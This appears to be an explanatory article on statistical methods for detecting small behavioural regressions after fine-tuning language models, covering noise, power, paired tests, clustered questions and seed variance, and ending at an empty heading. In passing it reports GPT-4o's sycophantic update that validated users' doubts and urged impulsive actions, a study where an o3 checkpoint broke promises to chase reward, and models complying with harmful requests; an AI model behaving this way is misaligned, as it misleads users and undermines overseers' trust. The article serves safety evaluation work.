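# Detecting small behavioural regressions after fine-tuning: noise, statistical power and multiple comparisons

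## What a regression check is and the two ways it can go wrong

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its general training, usually to make it more helpful, safer or better at a particular job. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. For example, training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may also make it refuse fewer harmful ones, and training it on user ratings may make it more likely to flatter users. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work, and AI developers use the word for a real worsening in a model's behaviour.

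A regression check looks for such worsening before release. Evaluators run the baseline, which is the model before fine-tuning, through a battery of tests. Each test yields one metric, such as a score for refusal, truthfulness or willingness to accept correction. The evaluators run the fine-tuned model through the same battery and compare the results. Someone then decides whether to release the model, investigate further or retrain.

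Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a large battery of this kind. One AI model probed each Claude model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and another scored the transcripts on several dozen metrics, including sycophancy, overrefusal and cooperation with fraud. Anthropic compared the averages with those of earlier models and concluded that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression from Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Claude Mythos 5. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI says of one of its own batteries that a more substantial deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories would have prompted further investigation.

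Most models pick their words partly at random, so a model's score can change from one run to the next even when the model has not changed. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing such scores, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. A lower score may therefore mean a worse model or an unlucky run. Evaluators raise a false alarm (a Type I error) if they flag a metric on which the model has not changed, and they miss a regression (a Type II error) if they fail to flag a metric on which it has really worsened.

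### Forty metrics, one of them down three points

Suppose a test battery has 40 metrics, each a pass rate on 500 questions. One metric is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and another is the share of false premises it corrects. The baseline model passes 90% on every metric. After fine-tuning, the model refuses 435 of the 500 harmful requests (87%), down from 450. We need to decide whether it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

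The 500 requests stand in for all the harmful requests that users might send, and a different 500 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a pass rate p on n questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 1.3 percentage points for the baseline and 1.5 for the new model. The difference between the two scores carries both errors, and its own standard error is √(1.3² + 1.5²), or about 2.0 points. (This treats the two runs as if they had used separate questions. Comparing the models question by question on the same set usually gives a smaller error.)

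A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, here that the true refusal rate is the same in both models. If it were, about 14% of comparisons like this one would still show a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. This share is the p-value, 0.14. Evaluators choose a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and flag the metric if the p-value is lower. With a standard error of 2.0 points, they would flag only an observed change of about 4 points or more, so the 3-point fall in refusal is not significant. The significance level is also the false-alarm rate for a single metric, so 40 unchanged metrics would produce two flags on average, one of them typically an apparent improvement.

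The p-value of 14% is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if nothing has changed. Reading it as the chance that nothing has changed is a mistake that people with advanced statistical training also make, according to *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies of how people interpret these quantities.

A confidence interval is more informative than the test's verdict alone. Miller calculates a 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which puts the change in refusal between a fall of 7 points and a gain of 1. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. The test found no significant change because this interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a fall of 7 points, which a team that saw only "not significant" would not know.

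The size of a gap between two scores is a poor guide, on its own, to whether the gap is statistically significant. Miller illustrates this with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on a coding test and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test, but trails by 2.5 on a test of harder mathematics. Only the last gap, the smallest, is significant, because it is measured on 5,000 questions and has a standard error of 0.7 points. The coding gap is measured on 164 questions and has a standard error of 2.1.

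Suppose fine-tuning did cut refusal by 3 points. The test flags only observed falls of more than 4 points, so it would detect this regression only if chance made the fall look larger than it was. The probability that a test detects a true effect is called its power. Here it is about 32%, so the team would miss the regression about two times in three.

Evaluators often calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the test would catch with a stated power, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level it equals 2.8 standard errors, which is a little under 6 points here. The test can still flag smaller declines, but less reliably. The baseline complied with 50 of the 500 harmful requests, and a model that had lost 6 points would comply with 80. Harmful compliance therefore has to rise by more than half before this test can detect the change reliably. Lowering the minimum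 detectable effect takes more questions or less noise.

Low power also makes the regressions a check does flag less reliable. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) warns that significant results from underpowered experiments are more likely to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse its sign. On the refusal metric, a true fall of 3 points is flagged only when the measured fall is 4 or more, so a team that caught the regression would, on average, measure it as about 5 points.

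### "Not significant" does not mean "no change"

A p-value of 0.14 does not justify writing "no regression in refusal" in the release notes. Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can only be evidence against the null hypothesis, never for it. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a non-significant result might mean a true absence of effect, a real effect that the study lacked the power to detect, or something ambiguous. The p-value alone cannot distinguish between these.

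A non-significant result can still be informative. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that the fallacy is a reason to explain the test properly, not to stop using it, because the value of such a result depends on what the test could have detected. If refusal had fallen by 10 points, the example's test would have flagged it about 99% of the time, so the lack of a flag is good evidence against a fall that large but hardly any evidence against a fall of 3 points.

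A deeper objection is that the null hypothesis itself is almost never exactly true. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* makes this case for psychology, where a true effect of some size nearly always exists and a larger sample would very likely have revealed it. The objection applies with some force to fine-tuning, since a developer who has just altered billions of weights has little reason to expect any behaviour to stay exactly the same. A release decision depends on how far each metric has moved and in which direction, so the developer needs to look at the interval.

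Developers' published reports sometimes describe a decline as statistically insignificant or within noise. In tests that combine disallowed text and images, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports general improvement over the previous model and adds that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant." The GPT-5.4 card describes a decline on erotic content as minor and of "low statistical significance". When an AI reviewer objected that Anthropic's draft system card left out a borderline result on sensitive content, the company replied that the result was within noise. Each of these judgements may well be right, but all three are compatible with a real decline, and the noisier the test, the less reassuring it is that a result falls within noise.

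### What a miss costs

Anthropic has published two accounts of declines in quality that its checks failed to catch in time. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Another bug corrupted the output, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next word from consideration.

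Anthropic partly blames noise, saying "we relied too heavily on noisy evaluations." The forty-metric example gives a sense of how small the chance of detection was at the early stage. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and ruins every answer it touches. The pass rate falls by less than a point, and a test with a minimum detectable effect near 6 points would flag that metric barely more often than an unchanged one.

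Better statistics alone would not have been enough. By Anthropic's account, the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random inconsistency and did not point to any single cause.

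The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dates from April 2026 and deals with three changes to products built around the model, chiefly the coding tool Claude Code. They failed in quite different ways:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Its evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so nobody missed the decline. The company judged the trade worthwhile, users disagreed, and it reversed the change on April 7.
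- On March 26 an efficiency measure introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. It got past code review and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and finding the cause took more than a week.
- On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives the model, to limit the length of its replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression on the usual evaluations. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of these showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic took the line out on April 20.

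Noise played a smaller part here. Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, but the problem with the prompt line was missed mainly because the evaluation that showed the drop was not among those run before release. The post gives no standard error for the 3%. If 3% means three percentage points, the refusal example shows how easily even an evaluation designed to detect the drop could have missed it. The drop is less likely to be a fluke because two models showed the same result.

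The faults in both episodes lay in the servers and the product, not in newly trained weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a regression that did come from fine-tuning. An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25 of that year, made the model markedly more eager to please, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began a full rollback on April 28.

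Even much more data on the existing metrics would probably not have changed that outcome, because none of the evaluations OpenAI used for deployment tracked sycophancy. Both companies promised broader evaluations in response. That is the right remedy for narrow coverage, but each added metric adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm wastes the time of the people who investigate it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI measured how well a second model could spot safety-relevant behaviour by reading the first model's written reasoning, and found substantial declines from GPT-5 Thinking in two groups of tests. After reviewing individual samples by hand, staff concluded that much of the decline probably came from the evaluation, because the monitoring model and the grader were applying different standards for what counted as suspicious or as influenced by a hint.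 OpenAI could not fully rule out a real effect in one of the two groups. It decided to leave both problem tests out of future system cards until it had repaired them, so it also temporarily lost two metrics. Chance was not the main cause here, and repeating the faulty measurement would not have exposed the fault.

Investigating a suspected regression can take much more work than this. In the autumn of 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse, although the company's own usage and headline metrics did not immediately show a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the response. A squad of engineers spent a working week solely on inventing and testing explanations, while the wider team triaged more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 feature flags and re-reviewed more than 100 code changes. They found no large fault that would explain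 a steady decline, but they did find smaller ones, including some underperforming older hardware and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Few teams could spend a week like this on every metric that dips.

Needless retraining is even worse. Suppose the model's refusal behaviour had not changed and the low score was due to chance. A team that adds refusal examples to the training data and retrains pays for a second run, risks making the model refuse too much, and has to test all 40 metrics again. The refusal score will probably recover whatever the team does, because a sample that unlucky is unlikely to come up again, and the team will wrongly credit the added examples.

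Tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% cuts false alarms on unchanged metrics to a fifth, but it also cuts the power to detect a true 3-point fall in refusal from 32% to about 14%. With the same 500 questions and the same noise, the team can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

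## Noise from the questions and from the model's answers

To get fewer false alarms and fewer misses at once, a team has to reduce the noise, and the method depends on the source. Question noise comes from testing on only a sample of the possible questions, and answer noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Much of the recent work on measuring the two builds on Miller, who set out the basic formulas in 2024.

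### Splitting the error of a single score

If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a single answer has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a pass. Averaging n independent answers divides this variance by n, so the standard error of the pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Some questions are harder than others, though. Let p_i be the probability that the model passes question i. The law of total variance splits the variance of one score into two parts:

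p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first part is question noise, the spread of pass probabilities across questions. The second is answer noise. A question adds most to it if the model passes half the time, and nothing if the model always passes or always fails. Now suppose the model answers every question K times and the evaluators average the scores. Only the answer noise shrinks:

variance of the average score = [Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / K] / n

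Adding questions reduces both the noise from the questions and the noise from the model's answers. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three hypothetical models that each refuse 90% of 500 harmful requests.

| How the model gets to 90% | 1 answer per request | 5 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses 450 requests, never the other 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
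| Refuses each request with probability 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always refuses 400, refuses the other 100 half the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A single run isn't enough to distinguish these models. For the third model, a second answer to every request would cut the standard error to 1.1 points, while 500 new requests would cut it to 0.9 with the same total number of answers. New requests always reduce the standard error at least as much as repeated answers do, but someone has to write them. In an example from Miller, where pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

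Repeated answers to the same question must not be counted as extra questions in the standard error formula. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, gave each model 225 short scenarios, 30 times each. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small, so the analysis uses each scenario's average score.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, to get rid of answer noise. At temperature zero, a model that answers in one word always gives its most likely answer, so a pass probability of 0.6 becomes 1 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, this rounding triples the question noise, which asking each question more times can't remove. It could also hide a regression. If the chance of refusing a harmful request fell from 90% to 60%,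 the model would still refuse every time at temperature zero, while users at ordinary temperatures would get harmful answers more often.

In practice, a model can answer the same question differently on repeated runs, even at temperature zero. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and used another model to label each reply as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On average, 7.8% of requests received more than one label across the five runs at temperature zero, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0. Part of this variation came from the grader, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. These figures also overstate how often two runs would disagree, because five runs give a label more chances to change.

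Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per request, because a single answer often differs from how the model usually handles that request. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, a single run matched the majority of five runs on 90.3% of requests. The mismatches matter when judging each request separately. In an average over hundreds of requests, these errors partly cancel, and the variance formula is a better guide than a fixed minimum to how many answers to collect.

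### The test itself or the questions it stands for

Whether question noise matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency's announcement of its publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Answer noise affects both, but question noise affects only generalized accuracy, because benchmark accuracy treats the questions as fixed.

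The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. For the third model in the table above, the standard error of benchmark accuracy from a single run is 1.0 point instead of 1.3. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed test without differing significantly on the population of questions it represents. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. On NIST's data, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions.

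Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness. One gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second model is certainly better on those questions. But the choice of questions alone gives a score near 50 a standard deviation of 5, so the result is very weak evidence about which model would do better on another hundred.

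A release decision is nearly always about the wider population of requests, because users will not send the 500 in the test. A common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and report the spread of the results as the error, but this is wrong here because the spread contains only answer noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, because its confidence intervals are based on this spread.

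### Comparing the models question by question

The baseline and the fine-tuned model usually answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. Subtracting one score from the other on each question cancels much of the effect of this shared difficulty. The p-value of 0.14 for the refusal metric was calculated from the two totals alone, so it doesn't take this into account.

Suppose the evaluators go back to the individual requests and find these counts:

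| | New model refuses | New model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| **Baseline complies** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 435 | 65 | 500 |

The models got the same score on 455 of the 500 requests and different scores on the other 45, a flip rate of 9%. Only those 45 requests are evidence of which model refuses more.

To get the standard error, let D be the baseline's score minus the new model's score on one question. D is 1 if only the baseline passes, −1 if only the new model passes, and 0 if they agree. Its mean is the true decline, δ. Its square is 1 on every flip and 0 otherwise, so the mean of D² is the flip rate, f. The variance of D is therefore f − δ². If nothing has changed, δ is zero and the variance is simply f. Averaging over N questions gives

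variance of the difference = f / N

or √(0.09/500) = 1.3 points here, well below the 2.0 from the totals. The 95% interval for the change now runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a fall of 0.4, where the earlier one ran from a fall of 7 to a gain of 1.

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on the flips in 1947, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt it to look for declines only. If the model has not changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided p-value is the chance of 30 or more heads in 45 tosses:

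p = [C(45,30) + C(45,31) + … + C(45,45)] / 2⁴⁵ = 0.018

where C(45,k) is the number of ways to pick k flips out of 45. Evaluators who would also have flagged an improvement should double this to 0.036. Either way the fall in refusal is now significant at the 5% level, although the scores are exactly what they were. (The choice between one-sided and two-sided has to come before anyone sees the data.)

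The exact version of McNemar's test is worth using even on large question sets when the p-value is close to the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models on 10,042 questions and finds a p-value of 0.049 with the usual approximation and 0.054 with the exact test.

How much pairing helps depends on the flip rate. For two models with 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate, the unpaired variance is 2 × 0.25/N = 0.5/N and the paired variance is 0.1/N. Kübler and colleagues point out that the unpaired standard error is too large by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. On 500 questions, it would be 3.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. A team that ignored the pairing would need five times as many questions to get the same precision.

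The gain from pairing is smaller in the refusal example, and it disappears if the models' scores on individual questions are unrelated. In that case, refusal rates of 90% and 87% would produce about 102 flips, and the paired standard error would equal the unpaired 2.0 points. Kotawala finds that a paired test needs a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, but these were pairs of different models, not versions of one model. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on 100 questions per language, and its paired standard errors range from 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. A team therefore can't assume a large gain and should count the flips.

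McNemar's test only compares the number of flips in each direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a model that scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions both before and after compression, even though 34% of its answers had changed between right and wrong. There were 34 flips in each direction, so the p-value was 1. If the questions had been harmful requests, the model would have started complying with 34 that it used to refuse, with no change in its score. Whether that was a concern would depend on which requests they were and how often the unchanged model's answers flip when it is run again.

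### The noise that pairing leaves behind

An unchanged model can flip many of its answers between two runs. The model that always refuses 400 requests and refuses the other 100 half the time will flip on about 50 requests, which is more than the 45 flips in the refusal table. The evidence for a regression in that table is therefore that twice as many flips went one way as the other, not the number of flips.

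The law of total variance applies to the difference between two models as it does to a single score:

Var(D) = Var(change in p_i) + answer noise of the baseline + answer noise of the new model

Difficulty that the two models share cancels out in the per-question differences. The remaining question noise arises because fine-tuning changed performance on some questions more than others. If fine-tuning had no effect, or the same effect on every question, the first term is zero and only answer noise remains, which repeated answers can reduce. Ten answers per question from each model would reduce the standard error for the two identical models from 1.4 points to 0.45. The scores are then fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Evaluators instead estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the per-question differences by √N.

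Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these components on a large scale. The method, which Wang calls all-pairs comparison, takes every pair of models with question-level results on a given test and computes the paired noise for each, over more than 100,000 pairs in total. Wang illustrates the gains with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
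|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little and together help a great deal, because each removes noise that the other leaves in place.

Wang's main finding is that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. It was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on 500 software repair tasks. At that ratio, sampling 36 answers per task instead of one would reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. Wang also found that with one answer per question, the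 standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, as in the refusal example, where both are 1.3 points.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending the calls first on new questions and then on new prompt wordings. This seems to conflict with Wang's finding, which might lead a team with a limited budget to repeat questions instead of writing new ones. The two results are compatible if Messing's figures describe the error in a single model's score, which includes the full effect of question difficulty. Wang's finding is about differences between models' scores, where the difficulty they share cancels out.

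Wang's finding may not hold for behavioural metrics such as refusal or sycophancy, because all the data came from tests with correct answers. Which source of noise is larger also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, answer noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and question noise at 0.2.

Repeating a test doesn't help when the evaluators never sample an answer. In many multiple-choice tests, they instead read the log-likelihood of each option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Running the test again gives the same numbers, apart from small computational differences, so only more questions will reduce the error. If the evaluators use the probability of the right option as the score, they remove the answer noise, and Miller recommends this where the model doesn't need to reason before answering. Giving 1 point when the right option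 is the most likely and 0 otherwise rounds the probabilities, as temperature zero does, and increases the question noise.

Another exception, probably the most important one for safety metrics, is a regression confined to a narrow kind of question. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model comply with 15 of the 500 requests that it always used to refuse and changes nothing else. The refusal rate falls by 3 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 points from question noise alone, because another sample of 500 might contain 8 such requests or 22. Repeating the same 500 requests would not reduce this standard error.

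### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume that the questions are independent draws, but in many test sets they aren't. A set of harmful requests may contain ten paraphrases of one request, or one jailbreak template filled in with fifty different topics, and reading tests have several questions about the same passage. A model that fails one question in a group is likely to fail the others, so each further question from that group adds less information than an unrelated one would.

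Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For groups of m questions it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. The variance of the score grows by this factor. If the 500 refusal requests were 50 templates with ten variants each and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The test would be worth about 91 independent requests, and the standard error of the baseline's score would be 3.1 points instead of 1.3.

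Correlations can be much higher than that. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule and has a ρ of about 0.9, so its effective size is only about 130 questions. Miller found that on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. But Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, put the median ρ at only 0.034 for software tasks from the same code repository.

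Qiu also repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and measured how much one model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. For the ten-template sets, the ordinary 95% confidence interval was about as wide as for the others, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

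The remedy is to treat each group as one unit. One way is a bootstrap, in which evaluators draw a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. They must draw whole groups, because drawing single questions would treat ten paraphrases as ten separate pieces of evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that turn broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for the grouping with a formula instead, by adding up the products of the deviations within each group.

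Pairing cancels out a template's difficulty, but the problem remains because fine-tuning may well change how the model responds to the whole template. If 20 of the 30 newly answered requests in the refusal example were variants of two jailbreaks, the team would have closer to 12 independent flips in that direction than 30, and the p-value of 0.018 would be much too low. In that case, the evaluators should calculate the average change for each template and resample the templates.

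Resampling whole groups requires a fair number of groups. In Qiu's experiment, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. With so few groups, the test data are not enough to estimate how much groups vary. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other questions or earlier models and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

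### Small tests and scores near 0 or 100%

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors assumes that the average score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for many independent scores, but it may not hold with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found the intervals too narrow. Even at 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also did badly.

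The formula fails completely at the extremes, where many safety metrics sit. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/50) = 0, and the interval shrinks to the single value zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that is compatible with the data, calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed score. For 0 out of 50 it runs from 0 to 7.1%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely has almost the same upper end, 7.0%. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that is harmful 1% of the time must be tested on 299 independent prompts before its chance of a perfect score falls below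 5%.

For a paired comparison of two models on a small set of questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for the correlation between the models' scores. The exact McNemar test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level however few questions there are, as long as they are independent, but it needs enough flips to reach significance. Five flips that all go the wrong way give a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Four give 1/16, or 0.063, so a metric with four flips cannot be significant at the 5% level, even with thousands of questions.

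## Variation between training runs

All the comparisons so far have been between two fixed sets of weights. A release decision needs only this kind of comparison, because a fine-tuned model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the baseline is worse for users, whether or not a second training run would have turned out better. The formulas for question noise and answer noise are enough for this comparison, without extra training runs.

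Developers often want to know whether a training recipe (the data, method and settings together) generally makes models worse, so that they can decide whether to reuse the data for the next model or blame a new reward for a rise in sycophancy. For that purpose, a single checkpoint, or saved set of weights, is a sample of one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares checkpoints from early and late in training in OpenAI's o3 line of models. The late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after being taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, and 9% of the time after being taught that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. Gaps this large are good evidence that the two checkpoints differ, but the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from one training run,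 as the paper acknowledges.

A second run would differ because training depends on random numbers, which the software generates from a starting number called the seed. The seed sets the order of the training examples. It also sets some of the initial weights in LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains small added matrices called adapters. Small early differences change every later update, so two runs of the same recipe end with different weights.

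Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem of variation between runs. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), repeating a LoRA run with the same seed changed the predicted label on 132 of 1,709 test items, although a repeat of full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, matched the original exactly. Even a perfectly repeatable run would be only one of the results that the same training recipe could produce, and repeating it would give no information about the others.

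Testing one checkpoint many times doesn't measure the variation between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports MATH500 scores of 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% from three training seeds, while sampling new answers from a single checkpoint typically moved scores by about 0.6 points on the larger test sets. An error bar of 0.6 points would be correct for that checkpoint but would greatly understate the uncertainty about the training method.

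### A limit that more questions cannot remove

Suppose a team fine-tunes R models with the same recipe and different seeds, gives them all the same questions, and subtracts the baseline's score from their average. Let σ be the seed standard deviation, which measures how much the true scores of models from this recipe vary. Then

variance of the estimated recipe effect = σ² / R + evaluation variance

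The evaluation variance combines question noise and answer noise, and it shrinks as the team adds questions. The seed term doesn't depend on the number of questions, so with one training run the standard error can't fall below σ, the standard deviation between seeds.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) derives a similar formula for comparing two training methods. If each run gets a fresh set of questions, extra runs reduce the evaluation noise as well, and each method contributes (seed variance + evaluation variance) / runs to the variance of the difference. Most teams reuse one test set, so some question noise remains however many models they train. If the recipe does more damage on these 500 questions than on others like them, every run will show the same excess. The spread between runs doesn't include this error,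 so the team has to estimate it separately, for example by resampling the questions.

In the refusal example, the new model refused 3 points fewer harmful requests, and the paired standard error was 1.3 points. Suppose the seed standard deviation is 1.5 points. The table gives the standard error of the recipe effect, in points:

| Training runs | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | Unlimited questions |
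|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

(These figures keep the evaluation variance constant as runs are added. In reality the new models' answer noise would partly average out too, so the errors for three and five runs would be a little smaller.)

With one run and 500 questions, the 95% interval for the recipe's effect on the refusal rate runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The interval for this checkpoint alone runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a fall of 0.4. The team can conclude that this model refuses less than the baseline, but cannot yet conclude that the recipe reduces refusal.

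If the team compares two recipes, results for both vary by seed, so the seed term doubles to 2σ²/R. With one run of each, the gap would have to exceed 4 points to be significant, even with a perfect evaluation.

### Estimating the spread from a few runs

These calculations apply when the team knows σ. If it must estimate σ from the same few runs, the multiplier of 1.96 is too small, because a few runs can land close together by luck. The t distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier: 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five. The next table shows the 95% margin around the recipe effect with unlimited questions. In the last column, the runs happen to have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

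| Training runs | σ known to be 1.5 | σ estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | ±2.1 | ±13.5 |
| 3 | ±1.7 | ±3.7 |
| 5 | ±1.3 | ±1.9 |

Three runs with an unknown spread give a wider confidence interval than one run with a known spread. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs. If three runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for σ is 0.8 to 9.4 points. With five runs and the same standard deviation, it is 0.9 to 4.3. These intervals assume that scores from different seeds are normally distributed, which is false if a training recipe usually works but occasionally collapses.

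Knopov and Shvai's paper grew out of an experiment with too few training runs. Knopov had compared two training methods with two runs each, hoping to show that their detection scores were within 0.01 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the experiment had about a 3% chance of showing this, and that an 80% chance would have required twelve runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

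Estimating the seed variance from other training runs takes less compute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* pools the seed variance from every training condition with more than one seed and applies it to the conditions with only one. A developer could do the same for each metric using its past fine-tunes. Ten earlier recipes with three seeds each would reduce the multiplier to about 2.1. This works only if the new recipe varies about as much between seeds as the old ones. That is a substantial assumption, but leaving out the seed term amounts to assuming that σ is zero.

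### How much scores vary between seeds

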